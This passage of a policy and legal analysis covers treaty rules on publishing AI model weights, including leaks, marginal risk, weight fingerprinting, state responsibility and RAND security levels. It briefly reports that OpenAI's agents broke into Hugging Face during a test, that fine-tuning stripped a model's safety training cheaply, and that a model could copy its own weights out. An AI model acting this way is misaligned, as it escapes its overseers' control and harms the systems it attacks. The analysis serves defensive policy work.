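States might also object to letting a rival's experts test their best models for dangerous abilities. Article XIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this objection. Officials of the coalition's technical body test models from declared training runs at the body's own facilities or monitored data centres, and member governments may receive only a summary. The body uses the results to decide whether the thresholds need changing, and it could use much the same tests to decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

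A rule that required only notice and testing would be weaker, because a developer could publish a dangerous model after testing it. It might still be a useful first step. In the staged plan that accompanies the draft treaty, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about large training runs and about deployments above agreed thresholds. They could also give notice of planned releases.

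### Making every publication a breach

Under the strictest rule, which counts leaks as violations, a state could not excuse a deliberate release by calling it a leak, and inspectors would not have to prove that a release was intentional. Each government would also have a strong reason to make companies protect their weights.

Some leaks will probably happen even if governments try hard to prevent them. Hendrycks and colleagues class insider threats and ideological leaks as "wicked problems", which need continual adjustment and have no purely technical solution. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers hold models covered by the agreement, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a leak in any year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If a leak counted as a violation, at least one state would probably break the agreement by accident.

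If an agreement treated a leak itself as a violation, a state whose model weights had leaked could not return to compliance, because it could not retrieve them. It might hide the leak or deny that the model was its own, just when the other members most needed to know what had leaked and how dangerous it was. A better rule would require the state to report the leak, and would treat concealment or poor security as the breach.

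The strict rule makes little sense for models under the cap. It would turn lawful open-weight releases into violations, even though others could lawfully train very similar models.

### Objections to restricting release

Technology companies made the best-known case against restricting release in a July 2026 letter, arguing that defenders need open weights too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted that openness also makes safeguards easier to develop.

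Both sides have money at stake. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a company selling access to a closed model gains from restrictions even if they make nobody safer. A platform company can gain when its open model becomes the standard, and a cloud provider can profit either way. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who needed the models for defence, though they do not make either side wrong.

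Openly released models can help defenders investigate attacks. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents, its response team ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. This also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

This shows that a defender can need a model that nobody else controls, but not that the model has to be public. Commey suggests that emergency responders could keep an approved private copy, or that providers could offer identified responders a special mode with careful logging. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that organisations have their own vetted model ready as a fallback. Commey also cautions that nobody has compared the models on the same evidence, so it is hard to tell how much difference GLM-5.2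 made.

Private copies would work better for a national response team than for a small company that learns of an attack on a Saturday night. An agreement that restricted release would therefore need a fast way to approve ordinary defenders for access. Models that are already public, such as GLM-5.2, would still be available for this kind of work.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, whose author advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, presents poorer countries' case for open release. It cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries had public cloud data centres and only 30 had centres that offered AI chips. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. Most other countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download an openly released one, adapt it to their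 own languages and laws, and run it without sending citizens' data abroad.

The paper warns that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers in places with less oversight. As evidence that buyers evade controls, it cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case is good evidence about chips but weaker evidence about closed weights, because smugglers cannot pass on a file unless somebody has first leaked or stolen it.

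The argument is strong against a ban on all releases, which would take away the small models that a country with few chips can use. It is weaker against a ban limited to the most capable models, because a hospital without a server cannot run a model with 2.8 trillion weights even if it is public. If a training cap is in force, nobody trains new frontier models, so the only further loss to poorer countries from a rule on release is access to older closed models.

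Some of that loss would remain, especially for middle-income countries with a national data centre. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes two ways to reduce it. One is to subsidise the use of models on monitored servers, which keeps poorer countries dependent on foreign providers. The other, which the paper prefers, is to let weights circulate and build safeguards into the chips that run them. That would preserve more independence, but many existing chips lack these safeguards, and people can already run small models on consumer hardware.

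The paper also points out that closed models can be tampered with. It cites Qi and colleagues, who weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own customisation service, using ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Unlike the developer of a published model, though, a company that offers such a service can close it or change what it accepts.

### The risk that one more release adds

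A more general objection is that a release may add little to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of its substitutes. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that is already public, publishing another adds little danger. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure when deciding about a single release. A treaty that forbade a company to publish a model no better than last year's public ones would burden the company for almost no benefit.

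Many small increases in risk, like the one OpenAI's tests found for gpt-oss-120b, can add up to a large one. A fixed capability level avoids this. A treaty could use marginal risk to exempt models that match what was already public when it took effect, and apply the fixed level to anything more capable.

The marginal-risk test also produces different results under a working limit, when a lawful substitute may take years to arrive instead of months. The first release above the cap then adds a great deal of risk, and a similar second release adds much less. A treaty that relied only on marginal risk would therefore become more permissive after every violation. Drafters could avoid this by leaving unlawful releases and leaks out of the baseline.

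### Who withholding delays

Commey builds the idea of substitutes into a mathematical model of a laboratory that already has a powerful AI model with both helpful and harmful uses. The laboratory can keep the AI model closed, give selected defenders early access and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. Commey asks which of these four policies leaves society best off.

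The model includes three groups. If the laboratory withholds its AI model, sophisticated attackers, such as hostile states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, for example by stealing the weights, distilling the AI model or using a foreign release. Defenders can look for a substitute too, but often have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to obtain, so publication helps them most.

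Each of the first two groups gets an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey writes λ for the rate at which this happens, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Benefits and harms count for less the later they come, at a discount rate ρ. The discounted time for which a group has a substitute is then, on average,

*A* = λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ)).

*A* rises with λ, so withholding the model gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes at a higher rate. This is the paper's main condition. When it holds, keeping the model closed delays defenders longer than attackers.

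In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. With a discount rate of 0.35, *A* is 2.09 for attackers and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding therefore gives attackers an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years. Commey chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

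Commey also calculates how much release adds by a particular date. After one year, there is still a 39 per cent chance that attackers lack a substitute and a 50 per cent chance that defenders do. Commey assumes that the model is somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Multiplying each group's chance by its usefulness figure gives a gain of 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders, so release helps defenders slightly more. Before about seven months, release helps attackers more, because neither group has had much time to find a substitute and the model is more useful to attackers.

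Neither result shows that release is the better policy. The full model also counts opportunistic misuse, the benefits of wide access, the number of defenders who can use the model, and a one-time cost for doing something irreversible. In the baseline, Commey gets these scores, where a higher number is better:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication with safeguards | −1.067 |
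| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Closed | −1.459 |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

The best head start for defenders was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. When Commey varied 13 of the inputs over 2,048 combinations, publication with safeguards came first in 43.6 per cent and keeping the model closed in 18.3 per cent. With wider ranges, the closed policy's share rose to 32.3 per cent, almost level with publication with safeguards. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities.

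The results also depend on the model's assumptions. It treats a substitute as either adequate or not, though a real one may help with some tasks and not others, and it assumes that search rates stay constant. It also takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input, so it cannot be used to estimate that harm. The paper is most useful for identifying what a government would need to know before claiming that a ban gains time, above all how quickly each group could get a substitute, which nobody has measured well.

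Commey's model can also help set a notice period. Early access helps selected defenders only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The baseline assumes that this takes defenders about five months on average. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening access to the AI model on its servers. In the baseline, 11 days' notice would give selected defenders about a 7 per cent chance of finishing in time, compared with 42 per cent for 90 days and 70 per cent for a year. A treaty requiring two weeks' notice would mostly give inspectors time to test the AI model, and would do little for the people who have to repair software.

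### If every major state is bound

Commey includes foreign releases among the sources of substitutes, but does not work out what happens if an agreement stops them. If the sources are independent, each group's rate in the formula is the sum of the rates for its sources, so an agreement that ends foreign releases removes their rate from the sum.

Suppose foreign releases account for 0.60 of both rates. The contribution is the same because a public release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. The direction of the result does not depend on this assumed value.

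| Situation | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Attackers' advantage, in discounted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's baseline | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.18 |
| Foreign releases end | 2.9 years | 10 years | 0.79 |
| Foreign releases end, but defenders get supervised access | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | −0.48 |

Binding every major state makes attackers wait almost three times as long, which is a large part of a limit's purpose. But it makes defenders wait seven times as long, because they relied more on public releases and cannot make up the difference by stealing weights, so the attackers' advantage grows. If an approved programme gives defenders access as quickly as they could have found a substitute before, as the third row assumes, the advantage passes to them.

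A ban without supervised access could still do more good than harm. If attacks are hard to defend against, it is better for attackers to have nothing to use than to have a slightly smaller lead over defenders. In a simpler version of Commey's model, harm changes in proportion to capability. With the baseline values and no supervised access, ending foreign releases strengthens the case for withholding only if a unit of attacking ability does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a unit of defending ability prevents. Biological weapons may well meet that condition, since vaccines take so long to develop, but it is less clear that software does. If defenders keep their access through a supervised programme, ending foreign releases strengthens the case for withholding at any ratio.

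An irreversible release would also do more harm under a limit, because the published model could stay ahead of lawful ones for years. Commey sets this harm at 0.38 for a release with safeguards. If it rose to about 0.73 and nothing else changed, keeping the model closed would be better than publishing it immediately.

An agreement would have to include nearly every country able to release a strong model, because a single country outside it could supply everyone. Most of the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese, so if an agreement bound only the United States and its allies, attackers would get strong models almost as soon as they would without it. American defenders could also still use the Chinese models, unless their own government stopped them.

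If a hostile state already has an adequate model, withholding another one does not take that capability away. Commey finds that withholding it then makes sense only if this prevents enough other misuse and irreversible harm to outweigh what defenders lose. A treaty could let inspectors lift the ban on a model after confirming that an equivalent is already widely available. For a leaked model, inspectors would have to weigh the help to defenders against the danger of encouraging more leaks. They should probably start by giving defenders supervised access rather than publishing another copy.

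## Which state is legally responsible

A government can be held responsible for published weights only after someone shows which developer they came from. This was easy with LLaMA, which circulated under its own name and matched Meta's files. But a leaker could post an altered copy under an invented name, or a company could present another developer's model as its own. Even when the origin is clear, lawyers would have to decide whether the publication counts as an act of the state or a private act that the state should have prevented.

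### Tracing weights to a developer

Investigators can compare two models' answers or their weights. Comparing answers needs only ordinary access to each model, and works best with questions that hardly any other model could answer. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a dispute over two models, Llama3-V and MiniCPM, in which the test was to match rare oracle bone inscriptions to modern Chinese characters. But the paper warns that models with separate origins often answer open-ended questions almost identically. Distillation makes a false match even more likely.

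The weights are better evidence, but investigators need the original file as well as the leaked one. After a leak from a closed developer, only the developer would have the original. An agreement could require developers to let inspectors compare the two, or inspectors could record a fingerprint of each large model when its monitored training run ends.

Comparing the files number by number is not enough, because anyone can reorder and rescale a model's weights without changing its answers (*FNF*, 2026). Newer methods use features that survive these changes. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each layer of a model stretches its input in different directions. Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, had a pattern nearly identical to the original's, while Llama 2's was clearly different.

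Zhang and Goldstein also estimate the odds that a match is a coincidence. They start with the table that gives each token a list of *d* numbers, and find the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. If the models started from different random weights, this rotation is effectively random. If one model came from the other, it is close to no rotation at all, or to whatever reordering the copier used as a disguise. The estimated probability of a chance match is

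*p* = *d*! × exp(−*t*² ÷ 2),

where *t* measures how closely the rotation matches the best reordering, up to a maximum of *d*. The factor *d*! allows for the number of reorderings that the search could have chosen from. If *d* is 4,096, coincidence becomes implausible once *t* passes about 245, only 6 per cent of the maximum.

This method made no mistakes on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, but Zhang and Goldstein accept that some combinations of disguises could escape it. It also treats two models as related if all they share is the random numbers they started from, and it would not link a model to one distilled from it into fresh weights.

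### The dispute over Pangu

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, the group HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made the model by enlarging Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and training it further, a technique called upcycling.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer, then compared models by how this spread changes from the first layer to the last. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also identified models known to be related, including a Qwen model that its developer had openly enlarged in the same way.

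Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware, and that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub. The accuser was also hard to assess. zhangxinyue (2025) describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. According to zhangxinyue, this author had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, which could explain the notice even if Huawei copied no weights.

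The statistical evidence was serious but not conclusive. Zhang and Goldstein later found the HonestAGI method 99.6 per cent accurate on LeaFBench. But the method reduces billions of weights to four short lists of numbers, and some pairs within the Qwen family also scored about 0.9. Even a good test, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, would produce about five false matches if investigators compared a leaked model with 500 unrelated ones.

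Training logs and saved versions from early in the run would be much stronger evidence than a fingerprint. If an international limit were in force, inspectors who had monitored the run could already have these records. Inspectors would have no such records from an illegal run, so its fingerprint might be the best evidence available.

Both companies in this dispute are Chinese, and Qwen's weights were already public, so no state's responsibility depended on the outcome. In an international case, a fingerprint could point to the wrong country. A fingerprint of Miqu, for example, would have led to Meta in the United States rather than Mistral in France.

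### When publication is the state's own act

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its Articles on State Responsibility. The UN General Assembly took note of the Articles that December. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as existing law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. No treaty expressly forbids publishing weights, so a release today would normally breach nothing. If an agreement did forbid it, four of the Articles would largely determine whose act a release was:

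- Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as a ministry, an army or a government laboratory.
- Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company running a prison, while they are using that authority.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

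An ordinary AI company fits none of these. A licence to train a model gives the company permission, not governmental authority. State ownership is not enough unless the government uses its control to bring about the release. China's golden shares in AI companies would therefore not by themselves make a release an act of China, but a government order to publish would. An employee who leaks weights has an even weaker connection to the state, because even the company did not authorise the leak. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary that this approach limits a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation, and recognises that private people act on their own account.

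The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, interprets "control" strictly. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it found that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and other substantial support. But it held that the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica was not Serbia's own act, because nobody had proved that Serbia ordered the killings or had effective control over the operation. By the same standard, a government that funds an AI laboratory would not automatically be legally responsible for the laboratory's releases.

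Article 11 applies when a government adopts a private act as its own afterwards. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it held that the continuing occupation became one when Iran's leaders approved it and decided to prolong it. A government would probably adopt a leak by ordering a company to keep the files online, but probably not by merely welcoming the leak.

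### The duty to take reasonable care

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to stop a private act. The usual standard is due diligence, a duty to take reasonable care to prevent people under its jurisdiction from causing a forbidden harm. A state can meet this standard even if the harm occurs.

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court held that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove that it knew, but the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled access to direct evidence. A country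 trying to prove that another government knew about leaked weights on its servers would face the same difficulty.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide. Once Serbia learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, it had to use all means reasonably available to prevent it. How much it had to do depended on its capacity to influence the people involved. Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts might have failed. But the court also held that a state breaches this duty only if genocide occurs. Under a similar rule for model weights, careless security would not be a breach until they leaked, so states that want to punish carelessness earlier would need to include a separate duty in their agreement.

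The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change deals more directly with private companies. The court advised that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate companies' greenhouse gas emissions, even though the emissions are not its own acts. It called the standard of care stringent because the threat is so serious. It also indicated that a state may commit a wrongful act by granting licences for fossil fuel exploration. By analogy, a state that licensed a forbidden release of model weights could be responsible for its own decision to do so. The analogy is limited because the opinion is not binding and mostly concerns environmental law.

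Governments disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but presented this as a voluntary norm. An AI agreement would therefore do better to state the duty explicitly than to rely on general law.

One model is Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires each state to take any necessary measures "to prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses very similar words about superintelligence. "Prevent" could mean that the state must succeed or only that it must make a proper effort. The ICJ held that the Genocide Convention requires only a proper effort, and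 it would probably read an AI treaty the same way unless the drafters clearly ruled that out.

### The stricter rule for space

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes a state directly responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continually.

The Liability Convention of 1972 adds a duty for the launching state to pay compensation if its space object causes damage on the Earth's surface, even if the state took every precaution. For damage in space, the claimant must prove fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it.

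In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, mostly for finding and removing the radioactive debris, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The 1972 Liability Convention did not require Canada to show that Soviet engineers had been careless.

Large training runs resemble space launches in that they are expensive, few organisations can carry them out, and the agreement would already require governments to approve and monitor them.

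The resemblance is weaker for damage. Satellite debris falls in one place and someone can remove it. Weights cause harm only through what their users choose to do, perhaps for years and in many countries. Few governments would accept unlimited liability for that harm, and those with the most advanced companies would have the most to lose.

### Five cases

In the table below, the originating state is the one under whose jurisdiction the weights were produced or held. The middle column assumes an agreement that forbids the release and requires states to take reasonable care.

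| Case | Ordinary rules | Rule modelled on space law |
|---|---|---|
| A state laboratory releases weights | The state's own act | State responsible |
| A licensed company releases weights | Private act, but the state answers if it permitted the release or failed to take care | State responsible |
| An insider leaks weights from a company | Private act, and the state answers only if it failed to take care | State responsible |
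| Another state's hackers steal and publish weights | Act of the hackers' state; the originating state answers only if it failed to take care | Both states responsible |
| A host state leaves copies online | The host answers if it knows and does nothing reasonable | Depends on how the agreement defines the responsible state |

The two rules differ least when the laboratory belongs to the state. Under Article 7 of the Commission's Articles, an official's act counts as the state's even if the official disobeyed orders, provided the official was acting in that role. A laboratory director who published weights against instructions would therefore make the state responsible. A technician who secretly copied the file for a private buyer might not make the state responsible for that act, though the state would then have to explain how the technician was able to do it.

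If a government approved a licensed company's release, it could hardly claim to have tried to prevent it. If the licence forbade publication and the company published anyway, the government might have a good defence, as long as it had supervised the company and acted quickly. The space rule removes that defence, which seems fair for deliberate releases because the government chose whom to license and could have inspected the company at any time.

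The space rule is harder to justify for an insider leak, because a state that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe as much as one that had taken none. But the ordinary rule can be too lenient on the originating state. Other governments would have to prove that a foreign company had poor security, while the company and its government would hold most of the evidence.

The strongest argument against copying the space rule in full is that a state's hackers could steal a rival's weights and publish them anonymously, leaving the rival to pay for the damage. The Liability Convention partly excuses a launching state when the claimant deliberately helped to cause the damage. But the rival would have to prove who the hackers were, and the excuse would not apply to claims from innocent countries. Under the ordinary rules, publication by an intelligence service is an act of its state (Article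 4), and publication by hired hackers may be one too (Article 8).

A host state is in a similar position to Albania in the Corfu Channel case. Files on a server in its territory would not prove that the government knew about them, but after a precise notice from another government, it could hardly claim ignorance. The host would then have to take reasonable steps, such as ordering the company to remove the files, but would not have to find every private copy. Under a rule that closely followed the Liability Convention, the host might even count as an originating state, because somebody had "launched" the weights from its territory. That would be a poor result for the United States if foreigners uploaded foreign weights to Hugging Face or GitHub, which operate there.

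A mixed rule would probably work best. A state would automatically be responsible for releases by its own laboratories and by the companies it licenses. It would be responsible for leaks and thefts only if it had failed to take reasonable care, but it would have to prove that it took such care, since it can get the evidence. Host states would be responsible if they ignored a notice. Article 55 of the Commission's Articles lets states replace the general rules with special ones like these.

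### When several states are involved

If hackers working for state B steal weights from a company in state A and post them on a server in state C, each state is responsible for its own breach. A may be responsible for poor supervision, B for the theft and publication, and C for leaving the files online after it learned of them.

Article 47 of the Commission's Articles applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, for example when they jointly run a laboratory that releases a model. An injured state can hold any of them responsible, but it cannot recover more in total than it lost. The Liability Convention has a similar rule for joint launches, and lets a state that has paid compensation recover a share from its partners.

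An agreement would also have to settle which state counts as the originating state. A company might be registered in one country, train its model in a second and keep copies in a third. Scher and colleagues consider a similar problem with forbidden research, in which a company in one country employs somebody in another to operate chips in a third. Their Article VIII makes each state responsible for stopping the part within its jurisdiction. The same rule would suit stored weights, because each country can supervise the buildings on its territory where copies are kept.

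Naming one responsible state in advance would simplify payments and reporting. States that launch a satellite together must agree on which of them will register it. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise register a responsible state for each large model before training begins, though the other states would still have to protect their copies of it.

### What the responsible state would owe

A responsible state normally has to stop the wrongful act and make full reparation for the injury. The preferred form is restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. Article 35 excuses a state from restitution that is materially impossible. Restitution would be impossible once thousands of people had copied the weights, because deleting the state's own copy would not remove theirs.

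The next possible remedy is compensation, which requires proof that the breach caused a loss. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ awarded no money for the failure to prevent genocide, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted it. A state with weak security could similarly argue that a determined insider would have leaked the weights even under better security.

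Proving that the leak caused a particular loss would also be difficult. If a leak raised the number of serious cyberattacks from 20 a year to 25, each attack would have only a one-in-five chance of being due to the leak. A court that required each victim to show that the leak had probably caused its loss would reject all 25 claims, even though the leak had caused five of the attacks.

Courts can be flexible about evidence and causation. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm during the war there, using overall estimates where the evidence was incomplete. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the court required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link but did not rule out claims over harm with multiple causes. States could avoid much of this litigation by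 agreeing in advance on fixed payments, perhaps based on the leaked model's tested capabilities.

Even a clear award may take a long time to collect. In December 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the damage in the Corfu Channel. The two countries did not settle the matter until 1992, for $2 million.

Satisfaction covers injuries that money does not repair. It can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. After a dangerous leak, an official account of what happened would help other states more than an apology. Article 30 provides for guarantees of non-repetition where the circumstances call for them. The state might promise to change its security laws or to admit outside inspectors.

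Article XI of the draft treaty sets out a procedure for demanding such an account. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Executive Council then decides whether there was a violation. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. An independent panel of experts would be better able to decide whose weights had leaked and whether the state had taken reasonable care.

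### Completed and continuing breaches

Under Article 14, a breach can be complete even though its effects continue. If the obligation was to prevent publication, the breach is probably complete when the weights become public. The International Law Commission's commentary gives a close analogy. When a state has promised to prevent the publication of certain information, publication may defeat the purpose of the promise, so the breach does not necessarily continue.

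Other breaches would continue. A government that left a state laboratory's download page running would remain in breach until it closed the page, as would a host state that ignored a valid notice. If the agreement made security a separate duty, poor security would also be a breach until the state fixed it. Good drafting can therefore ensure that the responsible state still has a breach worth ending, even though nobody can stop the model from circulating.

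An injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the responsible state meet its obligations. For example, it might suspend a promise to sell chips until the responsible state paid compensation and repaired its security. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they cannot include force. Once the responsible state had done everything the law still required of it, the injured state could not continue them just because the weights were still online.

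A state would have trouble justifying a forbidden training run of its own as a countermeasure. It owes every party the obligation not to train, so breaking that obligation would harm states that had done nothing wrong. The training run would also be hard to reverse fully, since developers would keep what they had learned.

Under Article XII of the draft treaty, states could sabotage computers or attack data centres as a last resort, on credible evidence that somebody was trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement. A leak alone would not meet that condition, but the article might apply to somebody who used the leaked weights to start a forbidden project. The sabotage or attack could still be challenged as unlawful, especially if it targeted a country that had not joined the treaty, because a treaty cannot remove an outsider's rights under the UN Charter.

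### Suspending or leaving the agreement

According to the Commission's commentary, the law of treaties determines whether the agreement itself survives a breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties respond to a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States has not ratified the convention, but many of its rules, including much of Article 60, bind states as customary law.

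Article 60 gives three options when a state breaches a treaty with many parties. The other parties can unanimously suspend or terminate the treaty. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example of this third option, and a cap on AI training would probably qualify, since each state accepts the cap because the others do.

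Whether a leak is a material breach depends on the state's conduct. A government that deliberately released a model far above the cap would probably commit one. Under a due diligence rule, a government that took reasonable care and still suffered a leak would not be in breach, so Article 60 would not apply. Careless security falls between these cases, and states would probably dispute whether it was a material breach. An agreement could reduce such disputes by defining which failures are material.

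A party could also suspend only part of the treaty. For example, it might suspend the limit on post-training so that its defenders could adapt the leaked model, but keep the ban on larger training runs. This would be safer than lifting that ban too, because the leaked model would remain the most capable one available. Unless the matter was especially urgent, the party would have to give at least three months' notice under Article 65, which is a long time to wait after a dangerous leak.

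Article 62 allows withdrawal on narrower grounds. There must be a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the article might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A leak could contribute to that chance by giving such a country a much better starting point.

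But the argument would face several obstacles. An agreement with rules on leaks would show that its parties had foreseen them. A leak might also make the training cap less useful without making it harder to obey. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube, the ICJ rejected Hungary's claim that political and economic changes had released it from a treaty, and reserved the argument for exceptional cases. A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, so an originating state at fault for a leak could not use the leak to escape the agreement.

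Most governments that wanted to leave would therefore use the agreement's withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the state makes this judgement, it could cite a leak even if nobody had breached the agreement. Finke recommends a similar clause with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long to construct. On this reasoning, the notice period should be short enough for members to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to train at the limit.

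Leaked weights could reach an outsider with suitable servers within hours, so even four months' notice would not keep members ahead. But members could download the same weights. A public leak therefore gives them less reason to leave than a secret theft that benefits one rival, unless they expect the outsider to train the model further while they remain bound by the limits.

Withdrawal clauses also cause disputes. Finke points out that North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia later suspended its participation in New START, a treaty on nuclear arsenals, alleging American non-compliance. Finke would include a withdrawal clause only if some country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier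 AI. A public leak could give an outside country that chance even if none had it when the agreement began, which is a reason to include the clause from the start.

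## Security duties before a leak and measures after it

States have to agree on what careful security involves before they can be held responsible for negligence. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the skill and resources behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should stop.

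| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multifactor login, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, a log of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
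| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a ban on devices near the weights, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

A developer at SL2 may have no real defence against its own employees. RAND also warns that one badly protected spare copy can undo otherwise thorough security. In 2024 it considered SL5 unattainable, and thought nobody could use standard products and methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

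The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a small number was unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the system. Suppose one server produces 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40 kilobytes of text. If its hardware capped output at that rate, a thief would need about 200 days to extract a 700-gigabyte model through it. A thief who controlled a thousand such servers could do it in about five hours. Rate limits therefore protect a small research cluster much better than a service with millions of customers.

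An agreement could require SL3 for ordinary closed models and SL4 for older models above the training cap. Its drafters would have to write the detailed rules, because RAND did not intend its lists as a compliance regime. Requiring SL5 would be unfair until somebody shows how to achieve it. But the agreement's main parties would probably be among the states capable of OC5 operations, and they could promise not to steal each other's weights. That promise would cost much less than SL5, but it would be very hard to verify.

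RAND's list also omits the danger that a model could copy its own weights to an outside computer. This danger became more obvious in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A security duty should therefore restrict the model's own access to other systems, in addition to people's access to the model.

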